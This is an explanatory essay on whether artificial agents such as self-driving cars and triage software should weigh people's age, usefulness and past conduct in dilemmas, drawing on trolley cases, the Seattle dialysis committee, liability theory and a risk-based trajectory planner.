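# Should an artificial agent's decisions in moral dilemmas depend on who the people involved are and what they have done?

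## The question and an example

Some machines and computer programs decide which of several people is harmed. A self-driving car that cannot avoid a collision may still be able to steer, and hospital software may rank patients for a scarce treatment. An *artificial agent* is a software system or machine that selects actions affecting people without a human choosing each one. A *moral dilemma* is a choice in which every available option seriously harms or wrongs someone. If an artificial agent may face a moral dilemma, its designers have to decide beforehand which facts about the people involved it should consider. It could consider only how many people are at risk, or it could also consider their ages, jobs and health, and which of them ran the red light. Philosophers disagree about whether who people are and what they have done should change the decision.

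### A car, person A and person B

A self-driving car rounds a bend and comes upon two people in the road. It cannot stop. It can only steer left, which will kill person A, or right, which will kill person B.

That is a *thin description*, which gives little beyond the numbers and the options. Nobody could say why the car should hit one person rather than the other, so a coin toss would do. If five people stood on the left and one on the right, nearly everyone would let the car go right. The number of people on each path is a *structural feature*, a fact about the situation rather than about who the people are.

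Now suppose A is 8 years old and B is 80. Does this change the right choice? Age is a *personal feature*, a fact about someone's identity or condition, like sex, health or social status. Many people are immediately inclined to spare the child, and one argument for doing so is that A stands to lose about seventy years of life and B perhaps ten. But B wants to live through today as much as A does, and has done nothing to lose the protection that everyone else on the street enjoys.

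Suppose next that B crossed against a red light while A had a green one. This is a difference in *conduct*, meaning what a person has done, either in creating the present danger or earlier in life. B took a risk that A did not take, and it seems unfair for A to be harmed because of it. But the usual penalty for crossing on red is a fine, and an 80-year-old may have started on green and been too slow. If age and conduct count at all, both count against B here. If the child had crossed on red instead, age would count in the child's favor and conduct against, though an eight-year-old is not held responsible for a mistake as an adult is.

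B might also have caused the whole emergency by throwing a crate into the road to see what the car would do. Some people who would overlook the red light would still hold the crate against B. But if B had caused the emergency by fainting at the kerb and falling into the car's path, B would not be at fault.

The last facts to add are unrelated to the crash. In one version B was convicted of a violent crime twenty years ago, and in another B is a surgeon. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) mentions a dilemma of this type that a critic invented to mock crash dilemmas in general, in which a car must hit either a criminal or a nun. The critic has a point, because it is odd for a car to act on somebody's criminal record. The surgeon's case is harder to dismiss. If five people will die next month without an operation that only B can perform, their deaths would be as real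 as the deaths of five people standing in the road.

A *rich description* of a case includes who the people are, what they did and how they are related. A *morally relevant fact* is any added fact that gives a reason for or against one of the options. Much of the dispute is over which facts are morally relevant, but people who agree on that may still disagree about whether a machine should act on them. For example, someone could think that B's recklessness weakens B's claim to protection and still want every car to ignore it, because cameras misread traffic lights and cannot tell a prank from a fainting fit.

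### What the trolley cases were for

The bare version of the example derives from a well-known case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the driver takes will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge. A mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one man would die instead of five, yet most people approve of the driver steering towards the one man and are appalled by the judge framing an innocent man.

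Foot wanted to know why. The doctrine in her title explains the difference by holding that a harm one may not aim at is sometimes permissible as a foreseen side effect, and the judge, unlike the driver, aims at a death. She came to prefer the view that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to aid them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would injure one man to aid five. *Shunted trolleys and other diversions* (2023) points out that Foot used the tram as an illustration, to show that her theory of duties could handle a case of that kind too. It became a riddle later, with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem. Lillehammer (2023), introducing the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, quotes her first statement of it, from 1976, in which she asked why a driver may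 turn his trolley to save five people when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy person to save five.

Trolley cases can test moral principles without details about the people on the tracks, and leaving those details out helps. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares constructing such cases to designing scientific experiments. The philosopher looks for a situation in which one principle permits what a rival principle forbids, then consults intuition about which verdict is right. Kamm stipulates that the one person who may die is "equal in all morally relevant respects" to each of the five. This is a control, like holding the temperature constant in a laboratory. If the lone workman might be a murderer or a father of six, a reader's verdict could be a response to that possibility, and then it would not be evidence about killing and letting die.

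Some authors did vary the past, but it was often the past of the person making the choice. In one version of the surgeon case in Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the surgeon has poisoned his five patients for their money, repents, and can now save them only by taking a sixth person's organs. Thomson thinks he still may not take them. The standard cases leave out nearly everything about the characters and histories of the six people whose lives are at stake.

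Facts about who the people are and what they have done can matter even when a case leaves them blank, as Thomson makes explicit. She writes that a bystander may turn the trolley onto the one, "other things being equal", and that anyone who does so runs a moral risk, because other things may not be equal. The five on the main track might be Mafia members who have dressed as workmen and tied the one man to the side track, hoping that somebody will send the trolley his way. In that case, she thinks, it is better that the trolley hit the five. Later in the same essay she replaces all six workmen with young children, or with people whom someone has shoved out of helicopters, and thinks that turning the trolley is still permissible. She made the swap only to rule out the idea that the workmen had accepted the risk when they took the job. But when all six are children, the two tracks still differ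 only in the number of people on them, whereas in the Mafia version they also differ in what those people have done. Foot also left room for facts about the people, remarking that it may matter whether the person about to suffer is "uninvolved in the threatened disaster".

### Why machines raise it again

Machine ethics, the field that studies which moral standards artificial agents should follow, adopted the cases for a different purpose. A philosopher testing a principle can stipulate whatever makes the test clean, but a car manufacturer has to install a procedure before anyone knows who will be in the road. Handing control back to the driver does not always solve the problem, because human reactions are often too slow, as Nyholm (2023) explains in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. The manufacturer therefore has to choose the car's responses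 in advance, and this is an ethical choice because different responses put different people at risk. Nyholm recounts that Kamm described an early version of this problem in a 1996 book. She imagined a self-driving ambulance that its makers must program either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if it runs into pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. Two decades later, the Moral Machine, an online survey, asked people around the world about dilemmas involving self-driving cars.

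Nyholm, drawing on earlier work with Jilles Smids, gives three reasons for caution in applying trolley cases to self-driving cars. The cases leave out all but a few considerations, set aside who is morally and legally responsible, and treat every outcome as certain. Every version of the example of A and B shares the third fault, since a real car would have only estimates of who will die. A rich description begins to repair the first two. Nyholm reports that Kamm agrees real crashes differ from trolley cases on responsibility, because in traffic we cannot assume, as trolley cases do, that nobody at risk is more to blame than anyone else.

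Some critics object that a car will never face such a choice, and Nyholm describes two versions of this objection. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash will also be going too fast to choose meaningfully among victims. Rebecca Davnall argues that, with working brakes, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Geoff Keeling replies that these cases are like the ideal gas law, which is useful even though it describes no actual gas exactly. We imagine the crash, he argues, to find out what our priorities are. The record gives the sceptics some support. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and there was no second person whom the car might have hit instead. Davnall may well be right about cars, but her argument doesn't apply to a hospital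 with two patients and one free ventilator.

### Vehicles, hospitals and language models

Scarce medical treatment was part of the discussion from the beginning. Foot imagined doctors about to give one patient a massive dose of a drug in short supply when five others arrive, each of whom could be saved by a fifth of that dose. She thought it was clear that the five should get the drug. If A and B are two patients who need the same treatment, the same kinds of facts about them come up, with some changes. Age now affects the chance that the treatment will work, and the conduct in question may be thirty years of smoking.

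The other, newer setting involves language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and respond in words. When people connect them to other software, they can also send messages, place orders or change records. An official might ask a model which of two families to evacuate first, or might let it dispatch the vehicle. A model that only advises is not strictly an artificial agent, because a human makes the choice, but it comes close to being one if the human follows its advice without reviewing it.

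These settings differ considerably in what the system can know about the people involved. A car has a fraction of a second to decide, and its sensors may detect a small figure and the colour of a traffic light but will not detect a criminal conviction. A hospital has medical records and often hours or days to consult them. A language model may have only what somebody has typed, which can be one party's account of what the other did.

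### Three positions

One answer is to keep personal facts out of the decision with an *exclusion rule*, which forbids a decision-maker to use certain facts even when it has them. Under a strict exclusion rule, the car would treat every rich version of the example like the thin one. It would still spare five people rather than one, but if the choice were between A and B, it would brake in its lane or pick at random, regardless of their ages or who threw the crate. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving took this position on personal features such as age. People who support excluding such features may still disagree about whether to exclude conduct too.

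Another answer is that only a few facts should count. The designers list these facts in advance, for instance that B caused the emergency or, in the hospital, that one patient is far more likely to survive, and the system ignores everything else. Most of the argument is then about which facts belong on the list and how much weight each should get.

The remaining position is to weigh every relevant fact case by case, excluding none in advance. The red light might count heavily if B ran out for a dare and not at all if B was running from an attacker. On this view, no list written beforehand will anticipate all such differences. Particularists, who hold that moral judgement does not rest on general principles, are its natural supporters, but someone who believes in principles can also hold it if those principles take a great many facts into account.

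A decision-maker can know everything about the people involved and still be impartial, so exclusion is not the only impartial choice of the three. *Impartiality* means giving everyone's equal claims equal weight, so that any difference in treatment needs a reason that would hold for anyone. If the car hits B because B threw the crate, and would have hit A had A thrown it, then it has applied the same reason to both. Similarly, a judge hears at length what the defendant did and is partial only if something like the defendant's surname affects the decision. Elizabeth Anscombe made a related point in *Who is Wronged?* (1967), a one-page reply to Foot. She denied that a rescuer must save the larger group, but she thought that a rescuer who picks the rich over the poor out of low regard for the poor acts badly. On her account, the rescuer is at fault for that contempt and would do nothing wrong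 merely by knowing who is rich.

People who accept impartiality can still disagree about who has "equal claims". Someone who thinks that A, who is 8, and B, who is 80, have equal claims to be spared will see a preference for A as bias. Someone who thinks that the person with more years to lose has the stronger claim will see it as impartial, since it would have favoured B at the age of 8. Impartiality alone therefore cannot justify an exclusion rule. Defenders of the rule must also argue either that the excluded facts give no reason to choose one person over another, or that a machine would do worse if it used them.

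## Whether it matters who people are

How urgently someone needs help, their chance of survival and their age all affect what they stand to lose. Their dependants and occupation affect what others would lose if they died. Social worth is an overall judgement of someone's value to the community, and group membership covers facts such as sex, race and religion. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle weighed nearly all of these features to decide which kidney patients would live.

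### The Seattle committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a physician at the University of Washington, devised a tube that stayed in a patient's arm and let doctors connect the patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly. Until then permanent kidney failure had always been fatal. The treatment centre that opened in Seattle in January 1962 had three machines, enough for about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought* (2010), a history of dialysis and health law.

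The local medical society appointed seven unpaid citizens to choose the patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962), a journalist, described their work in *Life* magazine. Doctors first screened out anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. They also advised the committee to reject everyone over 45, because older patients were more likely to develop other serious illnesses. They advised it to reject all children too, because the treatment might terrify them or stunt their growth, and because accepting them would mean turning away parents. The committee added a rule that only residents of Washington state could apply, since their taxes had helped pay for the research. One member admitted that this was arbitrary. The rules improved each remaining candidate's odds from about one in fifty to one in four.

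Members never met the patients or learned their names. They worked from case histories that the patients' own doctors had written, and some doctors wrote better than others. The agreed list of factors covered age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential. The state official thought the information so inadequate that he wanted a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist to look into each case.

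Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates. A housewife from Walla Walla could not commute to Seattle, and her husband could not afford to move the family. A chemist and an accountant were the best educated, which one member took as a sign of what they could still do for society. A small businessman with three children was active in his church. The surgeon saw this as evidence of character, and the housewife on the committee thought it would help him keep to the treatment, but the lawyer pointed out that it would also help him endure a lingering death. An aircraft worker had six children and was already too ill to work. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than a widow with six. In Sanford's retelling, the banker suggested passing over the chemist and the accountant because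 they had provided for their families, and the state official objected that this would penalise people for doing so. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the businessman and the aircraft worker.

The members disagreed about what to look for in a candidate. The lawyer believed in theory that a person's contribution to society should decide, but he doubted that composing a symphony would count for more with him than being a mother of six. The minister favoured patients with young children, because older children have already had a parent for longer. The labour leader did not care about job, education or wealth, but he wanted a candidate to have some religion because he feared that a patient without willpower would give up and waste the place. Alexander concluded that the choices were arbitrary and that each depended on who else was on the list. She wrote that a candidate could improve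 his chances by fathering many children, getting rid of his money and falling ill when few other men were dying of the same disease.

David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier made the best-known attack in a 1968 law review article, which Sanford quotes at length. They accused the committee of measuring people by the values of middle-class suburbs. "The Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys," they wrote. They accepted that doctors running an experiment might need wide discretion, but held that an established treatment called for an open and fair procedure. They found no perfect criterion, but preferred any of those they considered to ad hoc comparisons of social worth. The Los Angeles Times (1991) added that wives, people of colour and the unmarried had fared badly. The objection to the candidate from Walla Walla was her husband's lack of money, which shows how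 wives could fare badly without anyone arguing against women.

By Sanford's account, the committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when there was enough money to treat everyone who was medically eligible. University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* gives the date as 1967, when home dialysis freed beds. In 1972 Congress extended public insurance to most patients with kidney failure.

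### Would the reason hold for anyone?

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher writing in the same years, held that every moral judgement must rest on reasons that would hold for anyone, as impartiality requires. He called this *universalizability*. If I judge that the car should spare A, I must make the same judgement when the relevant facts are the same but I am the one the car hits. The fact that someone is Anna therefore cannot, by itself, justify sparing her.

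"Spare the churchgoer" passes the formal test because it names no one. Hare therefore asked people to imagine themselves in each position and see whether they could still accept the verdict. A committee member who favours churchgoers has to accept that he would be left to die if he had no faith. Many of the Seattle committee's reasons look weaker after that exercise. But Hare conceded that a fanatic might pass by sincerely accepting his own death if he turned out to belong to the group he despises.

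A machine can easily pass the formal half of the test. Software that ranked patients by church attendance would apply the same rule to everyone. That would resolve one of Alexander's complaints, that patients got a better hearing if their doctors wrote well, but it would not resolve the Thoreau complaint. Universalizability rules out favouritism but doesn't establish which general facts deserve weight.

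### Urgency and the chance of survival

The bioethicists Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) propose a more selective test in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. A principle that leaves out something relevant can be supplemented by other principles, but one that counts something irrelevant will make any system that includes it flawed. A lottery has only the first, milder fault. It ignores whether a patient would gain 40 years of life or 4 months, but it also ignores wealth and connections.

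They count treating the sickest first among the principles that take account of something irrelevant, which is surprising, since emergency rooms work that way. Suppose A will die this week without a liver, and B, whose disease is slower, will die next year without one. If livers are scarce only for the moment, treating A now and B later saves both. If they are always scarce, giving B a liver next year will mean that somebody else goes without, and how ill each patient is today is a poor guide to who has the stronger claim. The housewife in Seattle was thinking of a temporary shortage when she said that the doctors' estimates of survival time influenced her, because more machines might arrive in time for those who could wait. But the centre's medical director had told the committee to treat all five candidates as equally urgent, since none of them would live until another facility opened.

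In *Standing By Our Principles*, a reply to critics, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) say that Kerstein and Bognar, who proposed a rival scheme, disagree with them about this demotion of urgency.

The chance of survival is easier to justify as a criterion, since treating someone whom treatment cannot help saves nobody. But using it still requires a moral judgment about what to count. Persad and colleagues compare one 20-year-old who could live another 60 years with three 70-year-olds who could live another 10 each. Counting lives favours the three 70-year-olds, but counting years favours the 20-year-old, by 60 to 30. Some health systems also adjust each year for its quality. On the scale that Britain's health service used, a year with moderately impaired mobility counted as 0.85 of a healthy year. A patient used to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does, but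 this measure puts them at a disadvantage because of their disability.

### A fair share of life

If A is 8 and B is 80, the car could favour A because A has more years to come or because A has had fewer so far. These reasons usually support the same choice, but they can conflict. A 25-year-old whose illness leaves her five more years has less to gain from being saved than a healthy 60-year-old with twenty-five years left, but she has also had far fewer years so far.

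The second reason is the basis of the *fair innings* argument, which holds that everyone has a claim to something like a normal lifespan. A child who dies at 8 is denied the fair share of life that an old person has already had. Persad and colleagues describe a proposal by the economist Alan Williams to allocate treatment by how far short of a normal lifespan each patient would fall without help. They treat priority for the young as a form of priority for the worst off, measured over whole lives. They also argue from prudence that a person planning in advance how to spread life-saving treatment over her own life would put more of it early, to improve her chance of growing old.

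Opponents call this ageism. Defenders usually answer that age differs from sex and race because everyone passes through different ages. Today's 65-year-olds would have had priority when they were 25, so the rule need not treat anyone worse over a whole life. This answer is good for a rule that has long been in force, but weaker for people who are already old when the rule begins, since they get lower priority now and never had higher priority when they were young.

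A harder problem is how far to extend priority for the young. If people who have had the least life have the strongest claim, newborns come first, which Persad and colleagues think is wrong. They regard the death of a 20-year-old as worse than that of a 2-month-old, because the 20-year-old has plans under way and has received years of care and education that would be wasted without a complete life. Their *complete lives system* therefore gives the best chance to people between roughly 15 and 40, and a lower chance to those younger or older. Under this system A, at 8, would rank below a 25-year-old. Persad and colleagues defend priority for the young because the young have had fewer years of life, but they limit that priority by appealing to investment and personality. An 8-year-old could reasonably object that education she has not yet received should not count against her.

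Age can also affect decisions for reasons unrelated to fair shares. The disability-adjusted life-year, a measure of disease burden that the World Health Organization adopted, originally gave extra weight to years in the middle of life, on the grounds that children and old people depend on people of that age. A patient's age can therefore be used as a measure of how much life she has had or of how useful she is to others.

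### The surgeon's patients

The case in which B is a surgeon with five patients to save is about B's usefulness to others. The bioethicist Brock discusses a hospital version in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* (2003), where a scarce medicine can save either two ordinary patients or one surgeon who will then save five others. Saving those five is an *indirect benefit*, one that reaches people other than the patient through the patient's recovery. Brock accepts that such a benefit is as real as a direct one.

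He counters this with an argument from fairness. Following the philosopher John Broome, he treats a claim as a duty owed to the person herself. Suppose two groups of patients have the same disease, and one group is employed while the other is retired. Curing the workers also helps their employers. That benefit may be a reason to treat the workers, but no one owes it to them, so it doesn't strengthen their claims. The two groups' claims are therefore equal, and fairness requires giving them equal chances of treatment.

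Kamm argues, as Brock reports it, that treating the workers first treats the retired as mere means, because they lose their chance solely for not being useful to somebody else. It doesn't use the workers, who need and want the drug. Kamm allows one kind of exception. If a drug could go to either of two patients, and one of them runs fast enough to carry a share to a third person with the same disease, she thinks it fair to choose the runner. The third person needs the drug itself, whereas the surgeon's patients need the surgeon. James Griffin objected that the resource is medicine as a whole, which includes surgeons. Brock doubts this, and replies that even if Griffin were right, the other patients would still have claims equal to the surgeon's and should have a fair chance.

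In *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, Persad and du Toit (2019) argue against the idea that a resource should serve only the purpose it was designed for. Thalidomide was developed as a sedative and later turned out to treat cancer, and nobody thinks doctors should hesitate to use it for that. They conclude that health policy should give indirect benefits no lower priority than direct ones. Their argument is about priorities for whole populations, where Brock largely agrees with them. He thinks counting indirect benefits is most unfair when someone chooses between individual patients, but that a large enough benefit could outweigh the unfairness even then.

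The argument about claims applies to the road, but the argument about what a drug is for does not, because nothing in a car's steering obviously corresponds to a drug's purpose. Five people standing in the road each have a claim that the car not hit them. B's five patients have a great deal at stake, but they have no such claim on the car, and other people's need for B does not make B's own claim stronger than A's. This is a principled reason to count the people in the road and ignore B's profession, though Brock's concession means it could be outweighed if thousands of lives depended on B. Brock also gives two practical reasons for caution. A decision-maker who starts counting indirect benefits has no obvious place to stop, and prejudice easily distorts estimates of usefulness. For example, people tend to give little weight to unpaid work in the home, which is mostly done by women.

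### What the later frameworks kept

The complete lives system uses five principles: priority for the young, prognosis, the number of lives saved, a lottery between roughly equal candidates, and usefulness. Usefulness counts only in a public health emergency, and then only in a narrow sense, such as making the vaccine that others need. The system considers few facts about a patient compared with Seattle's list.

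| Fact about the patient | Seattle committee | Complete lives system |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Candidates assumed equal | Not used |
| Likely benefit from treatment | Doctors screened for it; members also guessed at willpower | Used |
| Age | No one over 45, no children | Most priority from about 15 to 40 |
| Dependants | Weighed | Not used |
| Occupation | Weighed | Only in an emergency, for people needed to save others |
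| Income and wealth | Weighed | Not used |
| Church activity | Some members took it as a sign of character | Not used |

Official policy moved in the same direction. In 2009 a committee advising the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, drafted guidance on allocating ventilators in a severe influenza pandemic. According to Sanford, the committee cited the outcry over Seattle and rejected social worth outright as a criterion. It found merit in saving the most lives, saving the most years of life and giving everyone a chance to live through each stage of life. It called priority for health workers "highly controversial" and asked for good evidence that it was necessary and would work.

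In 2009, the American rules for allocating organs scored patients by urgency, waiting time and biological match. The weights varied by organ, with waiting time counting most for kidneys and urgency for hearts. The rules did not consider dependants, jobs or reputation. Persad and colleagues found two ways that people still gamed them. Some transplant centres misreported how ill their patients were. Well-off patients joined several waiting lists at once, which shows that a formula can favour the rich without counting wealth if it counts something money can buy.

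### The rider with the helmet

Even the chance of survival, which seems the safest personal fact for a machine to use, raises a problem. In a case from the philosopher Patrick Lin, which Robohub (2014) took from an article he wrote for *WIRED*, a self-driving car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet.

Suppose a car must hit one of two riders, and the collision would kill the rider with a helmet three times in ten and the rider without one six times in ten. A car that minimises expected deaths will always hit the rider with the helmet, causing an average of 0.3 deaths per crash. Ignoring helmets and choosing at random would raise the average to 0.45. But minimising deaths in this way singles out the rider who took the precaution. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* reports Lin's suggestion that the same logic would lead the car to hit Volvos over other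 cars, because of their good safety record. He compares such a system to the targeting algorithms of military weapons.

Hospitals apply the same principle when they favour patients with a good prognosis, since they also consider how much their choice changes each person's chance of living. Robustness often helps a patient, because a robust patient tends to gain more from a ventilator than a frail one, but it counts against someone on the road, because a robust person loses less by being hit. If a blow would certainly kill B, who is 80, but A, who is 8, might survive it, a car that minimised expected deaths would steer towards A, which is the opposite of what the fair innings argument recommends.

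The bareheaded rider has more to lose in the crash, and one could defend the car by saying that this gives that rider the stronger claim. But this defense leaves out that the other rider is safer because of a decision to wear a helmet. The state official in Seattle made the same complaint when the banker wanted to pass over the men who had saved for their families. Neither the chemist nor the helmeted rider has done anything to deserve worse treatment, though how far past conduct should count is a separate dispute.

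This rule also faces a practical objection. Reason's *Applied Philosophy* points out that if every car followed it, riders would have an incentive to leave their helmets at home, and more of them would be hurt in ordinary accidents, which are far more common than a forced choice between two motorcyclists. Probably few riders would give up a helmet over so remote a danger, but a few would be enough to cancel the gain, because forced choices are rare and the rule would save very few lives.

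## Whether it matters what people have done

The rider with the helmet was prudent, and a car that minimised expected deaths would hit him because of it. A more common proposal is that careless or wrongful conduct should count against people. If B threw the crate that caused the emergency, B seems to have a weaker complaint than A about being hit. But the case for counting conduct is much stronger for some kinds of conduct than for others.

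### Four kinds of conduct

B may have created the danger, for instance by throwing the crate or running out in front of the car too late for it to brake.

B may instead have broken a rule without creating the danger. Suppose the car's brakes fail on a hill while B is cycling across its path without the bell that the law requires. The missing bell did not contribute to the emergency. Crossing on red is harder to classify. B created the danger if the car has to swerve because B stepped out, but not if the brakes failed, even though B is standing where the car might otherwise have steered safely.

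In a hospital, the conduct at issue has often caused the patient's own need, as when a heavy drinker needs a new liver. Some wrongs have no connection with the present danger, like the violent crime B was convicted of twenty years ago.

### Who should bear a risk that someone created

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen (2020) argues that people who create a danger should normally bear it. In his main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot brake in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards Sven, even though staying on course risks three lives rather than one.

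Kauppinen then changes why the three are in the road. Now they are marathon runners who were sent the wrong way by a misleading sign and jump a traffic barrier because they believe the road is closed to cars. In this case he thinks the driver should steer towards the one man on the footpath. The runners caused the emergency, as the students did, but they could not have known that they would. In another case, two people push a third into the road over a perceived insult, and he thinks the driver should steer towards the two who pushed.

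Kauppinen calls the students *liable*, a term from the ethics of self-defence. A person is liable to a harm when she has forfeited her right not to suffer it through something she has done, so that the harm does not wrong her. Kauppinen holds that someone who creates a danger is liable only if she could have known that her act carried a real risk of creating it, had an alternative that was not unreasonably burdensome, and acted voluntarily. The marathon runners are not liable, because they could not have known of the risk. The students would not be liable if they had been fleeing a terrorist attack, because they would have had no reasonable alternative.

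The argument for this is about fairness. If the truck hits the students, they have lost a gamble they chose to take, which philosophers call bad *option luck*. If it hits Sven, he has suffered bad *brute luck*, because he chose no such gamble. Kauppinen also applies the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test of which principles people could reasonably reject. Sven has a strong objection to a principle that makes him bear the harm from the students' race. The students have a weaker objection to bearing it themselves, since they could easily have avoided the danger.

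A person can be liable in this sense without having behaved badly. Jeff McMahan, on whose work Kauppinen draws, imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control in freak circumstances and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan concludes that the driver is not to blame but is liable to a low degree, because he chose to drive and knew that driving can endanger others. Kauppinen extends this to passengers. If a self-driving car must either hit a sunbather in a park or take its passenger into a ravine, he thinks it should by default protect the sunbather. Because the passenger's liability is slight, he suggests that the car might instead hold a weighted lottery, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of going into the ravine.

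Some writers on crash algorithms defend a simpler distinction, between people who are involved in an emergency and people who are not. On this view, a car may minimise harm among those already on the road, but it may not drive into a café to save them. One definition, in the spirit of Foot, counts people as uninvolved if the car would miss them if it stayed on its current path. Another, based on Thomson's 1976 paper, counts them as uninvolved if they can reasonably expect to be safe where they are. In Thomson's example, five workmen on the main track know the danger and earn extra pay for it, while a picnicker is on the side track because the mayor invited him to have lunch there and guaranteed that it was safe. Thomson argued that if the mayor is at the switch, the picnicker has the stronger claim against him, and the trolley should hit the five.

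The two definitions disagree about a jaywalker in the next lane. The car would miss the jaywalker if it carried straight on, but the jaywalker had no right to feel safe there. Neither definition depends on fault, since Thomson's workmen did nothing wrong. That is an advantage for a machine, because a map can show where the footpaths are. But the distinction helps little with A and B, who are both in the road.

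### Liability and desert

*Desert* is the idea that a person's conduct can make it fitting that they fare better or worse. If B deserves to suffer, B's suffering is fitting even when it spares nobody else. Liability of Kauppinen's kind matters only when harm has to fall on someone. If the car could stop in time, B's having thrown the crate would give it no reason to hit B. Desert can also last for years and apply in unrelated situations, whereas this kind of liability is limited to the danger the person created. Kauppinen insists that the students do not deserve to be run over.

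| What B did | Is B liable to the harm? | Does B deserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Created the danger | Yes, if B could foresee and reasonably avoid it | Perhaps some penalty, but hardly death |
| Broke a rule that made no difference to the danger | No | At most the usual penalty |
| Drank heavily and now needs a liver | Disputed | Only if heavy drinking is a moral failing |
| Committed an unrelated crime | No | Perhaps, but a court has already set the penalty |

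The drinker is the difficult case. He has not endangered anyone directly, but livers are scarce, so someone else may die waiting because he has joined the queue. A supporter of Kauppinen's argument could call that a danger he created. But the conditions for liability are hard to meet. Addiction makes drinking less than fully voluntary, and many heavy drinkers never need a transplant. A man of 25 can hardly know that he will be competing with somebody for an organ at 55. Doctors may have a separate reason to ask about drinking, because a patient who still drinks could damage the new liver. That reason concerns the transplant's chance of success, and it no longer applies to someone who has stopped for good.

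B's old conviction could matter only if it means B deserves worse treatment, and that gives a car little reason to act. A court has already decided B's punishment for the crime, and running B over would add to it. The conviction may also partly reflect whom the police were watching. Lorente (2020), in *Driven towards a moral crash*, considers a more general version, in which everyone has a score for their past deeds, modelled on China's social credit system, and the car spares whoever has the higher score. He rejects the proposal because such scores tend to be opaque and arbitrary and would threaten privacy. European Union law now bans some scoring of this kind.

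### Responsibility in a trajectory planner

The idea that people responsible for a risk should bear more of it has already been built into software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a *trajectory planner*, the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses its path over the next few seconds. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and selects the path with the lowest penalty score.

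Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates harm from the two parties' masses and speeds, the angle of collision and the area of impact. For example, if a 1,600-kilogram car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 95 per cent of their relative speed, and the car's by about 5 per cent. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out personal features such as age and sex.

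Their planner combines five principles. One sets a maximum acceptable risk, and the planner takes a path above that limit only if there is no alternative. The others each contribute a term to the cost of a path:

- The *Bayes* term is the average risk across all road users.
- The *equality* term is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The *maximin* term is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. An adjustable exponent can reduce its influence.
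- The *responsibility* term multiplies each person's risk by a number *r*, which is 0 for someone with no responsibility and always less than 1. The planner subtracts this term from the rest.

In normal driving, the planner also considers comfort and progress towards the destination. When no acceptable path remains, it considers only risk.

The planner determines responsibility by calculating the area that each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside a road user's area, that road user counts as responsible for it. Drivers also get a small *r* however well they behave, because heavy vehicles bring most of the danger to the road. A driver who would run into the vehicle ahead gets one too. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of *r* for each violation to future research.

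The planner gives every driver a small *r*, which resembles Kauppinen's view of passengers. For pedestrians, however, its test is whether they are somewhere the rules forbid, while Kauppinen asks whether they could have foreseen the danger and reasonably avoided creating it. The planner would therefore treat the lost marathon runners as responsible, although Kauppinen thinks they are not. It could also penalise someone who was crossing on red when a car's brakes happened to fail.

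### When B crosses on red

Suppose B crossed on red, and the car will certainly hit whichever person it steers towards. It would hit B a little faster, so the estimated harm is 0.8 for B and 0.6 for A. To keep the arithmetic simple, only A and B count as road users.

If the car considered only the average risk, it would hit A, because the average would be 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3 for hitting A and 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4 for hitting B. If it also reduced B's weight by a fraction *r* because B crossed on red, the weighted average for hitting B would be 0.4 × (1 − *r*). This falls below 0.3 when *r* is above 0.25, and the car would then hit B instead. If the two harms were equal, any discount would make the car hit B.

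The full planner gives a different answer, because responsibility reduces only the Bayes term. The equality and maximin terms still count B's risk in full. With equal weights for all the principles and no adjustment to the maximin term, the costs are:

| Term | Steer towards A | Steer towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Equality | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Maximin | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Responsibility | 0 | −0.4*r* |
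| Total | 1.5 | 2.0 − 0.4*r* |

Even if *r* were almost 1, hitting B would cost about 1.6, so the car would hit A however reckless B had been. With these weights, B's fault can change the choice only if the two harms are close, with the harm to A more than four-fifths of the harm to B. If the harm to A were 0.76, for example, hitting A would cost 1.9 and the choice would again change at *r* = 0.25.

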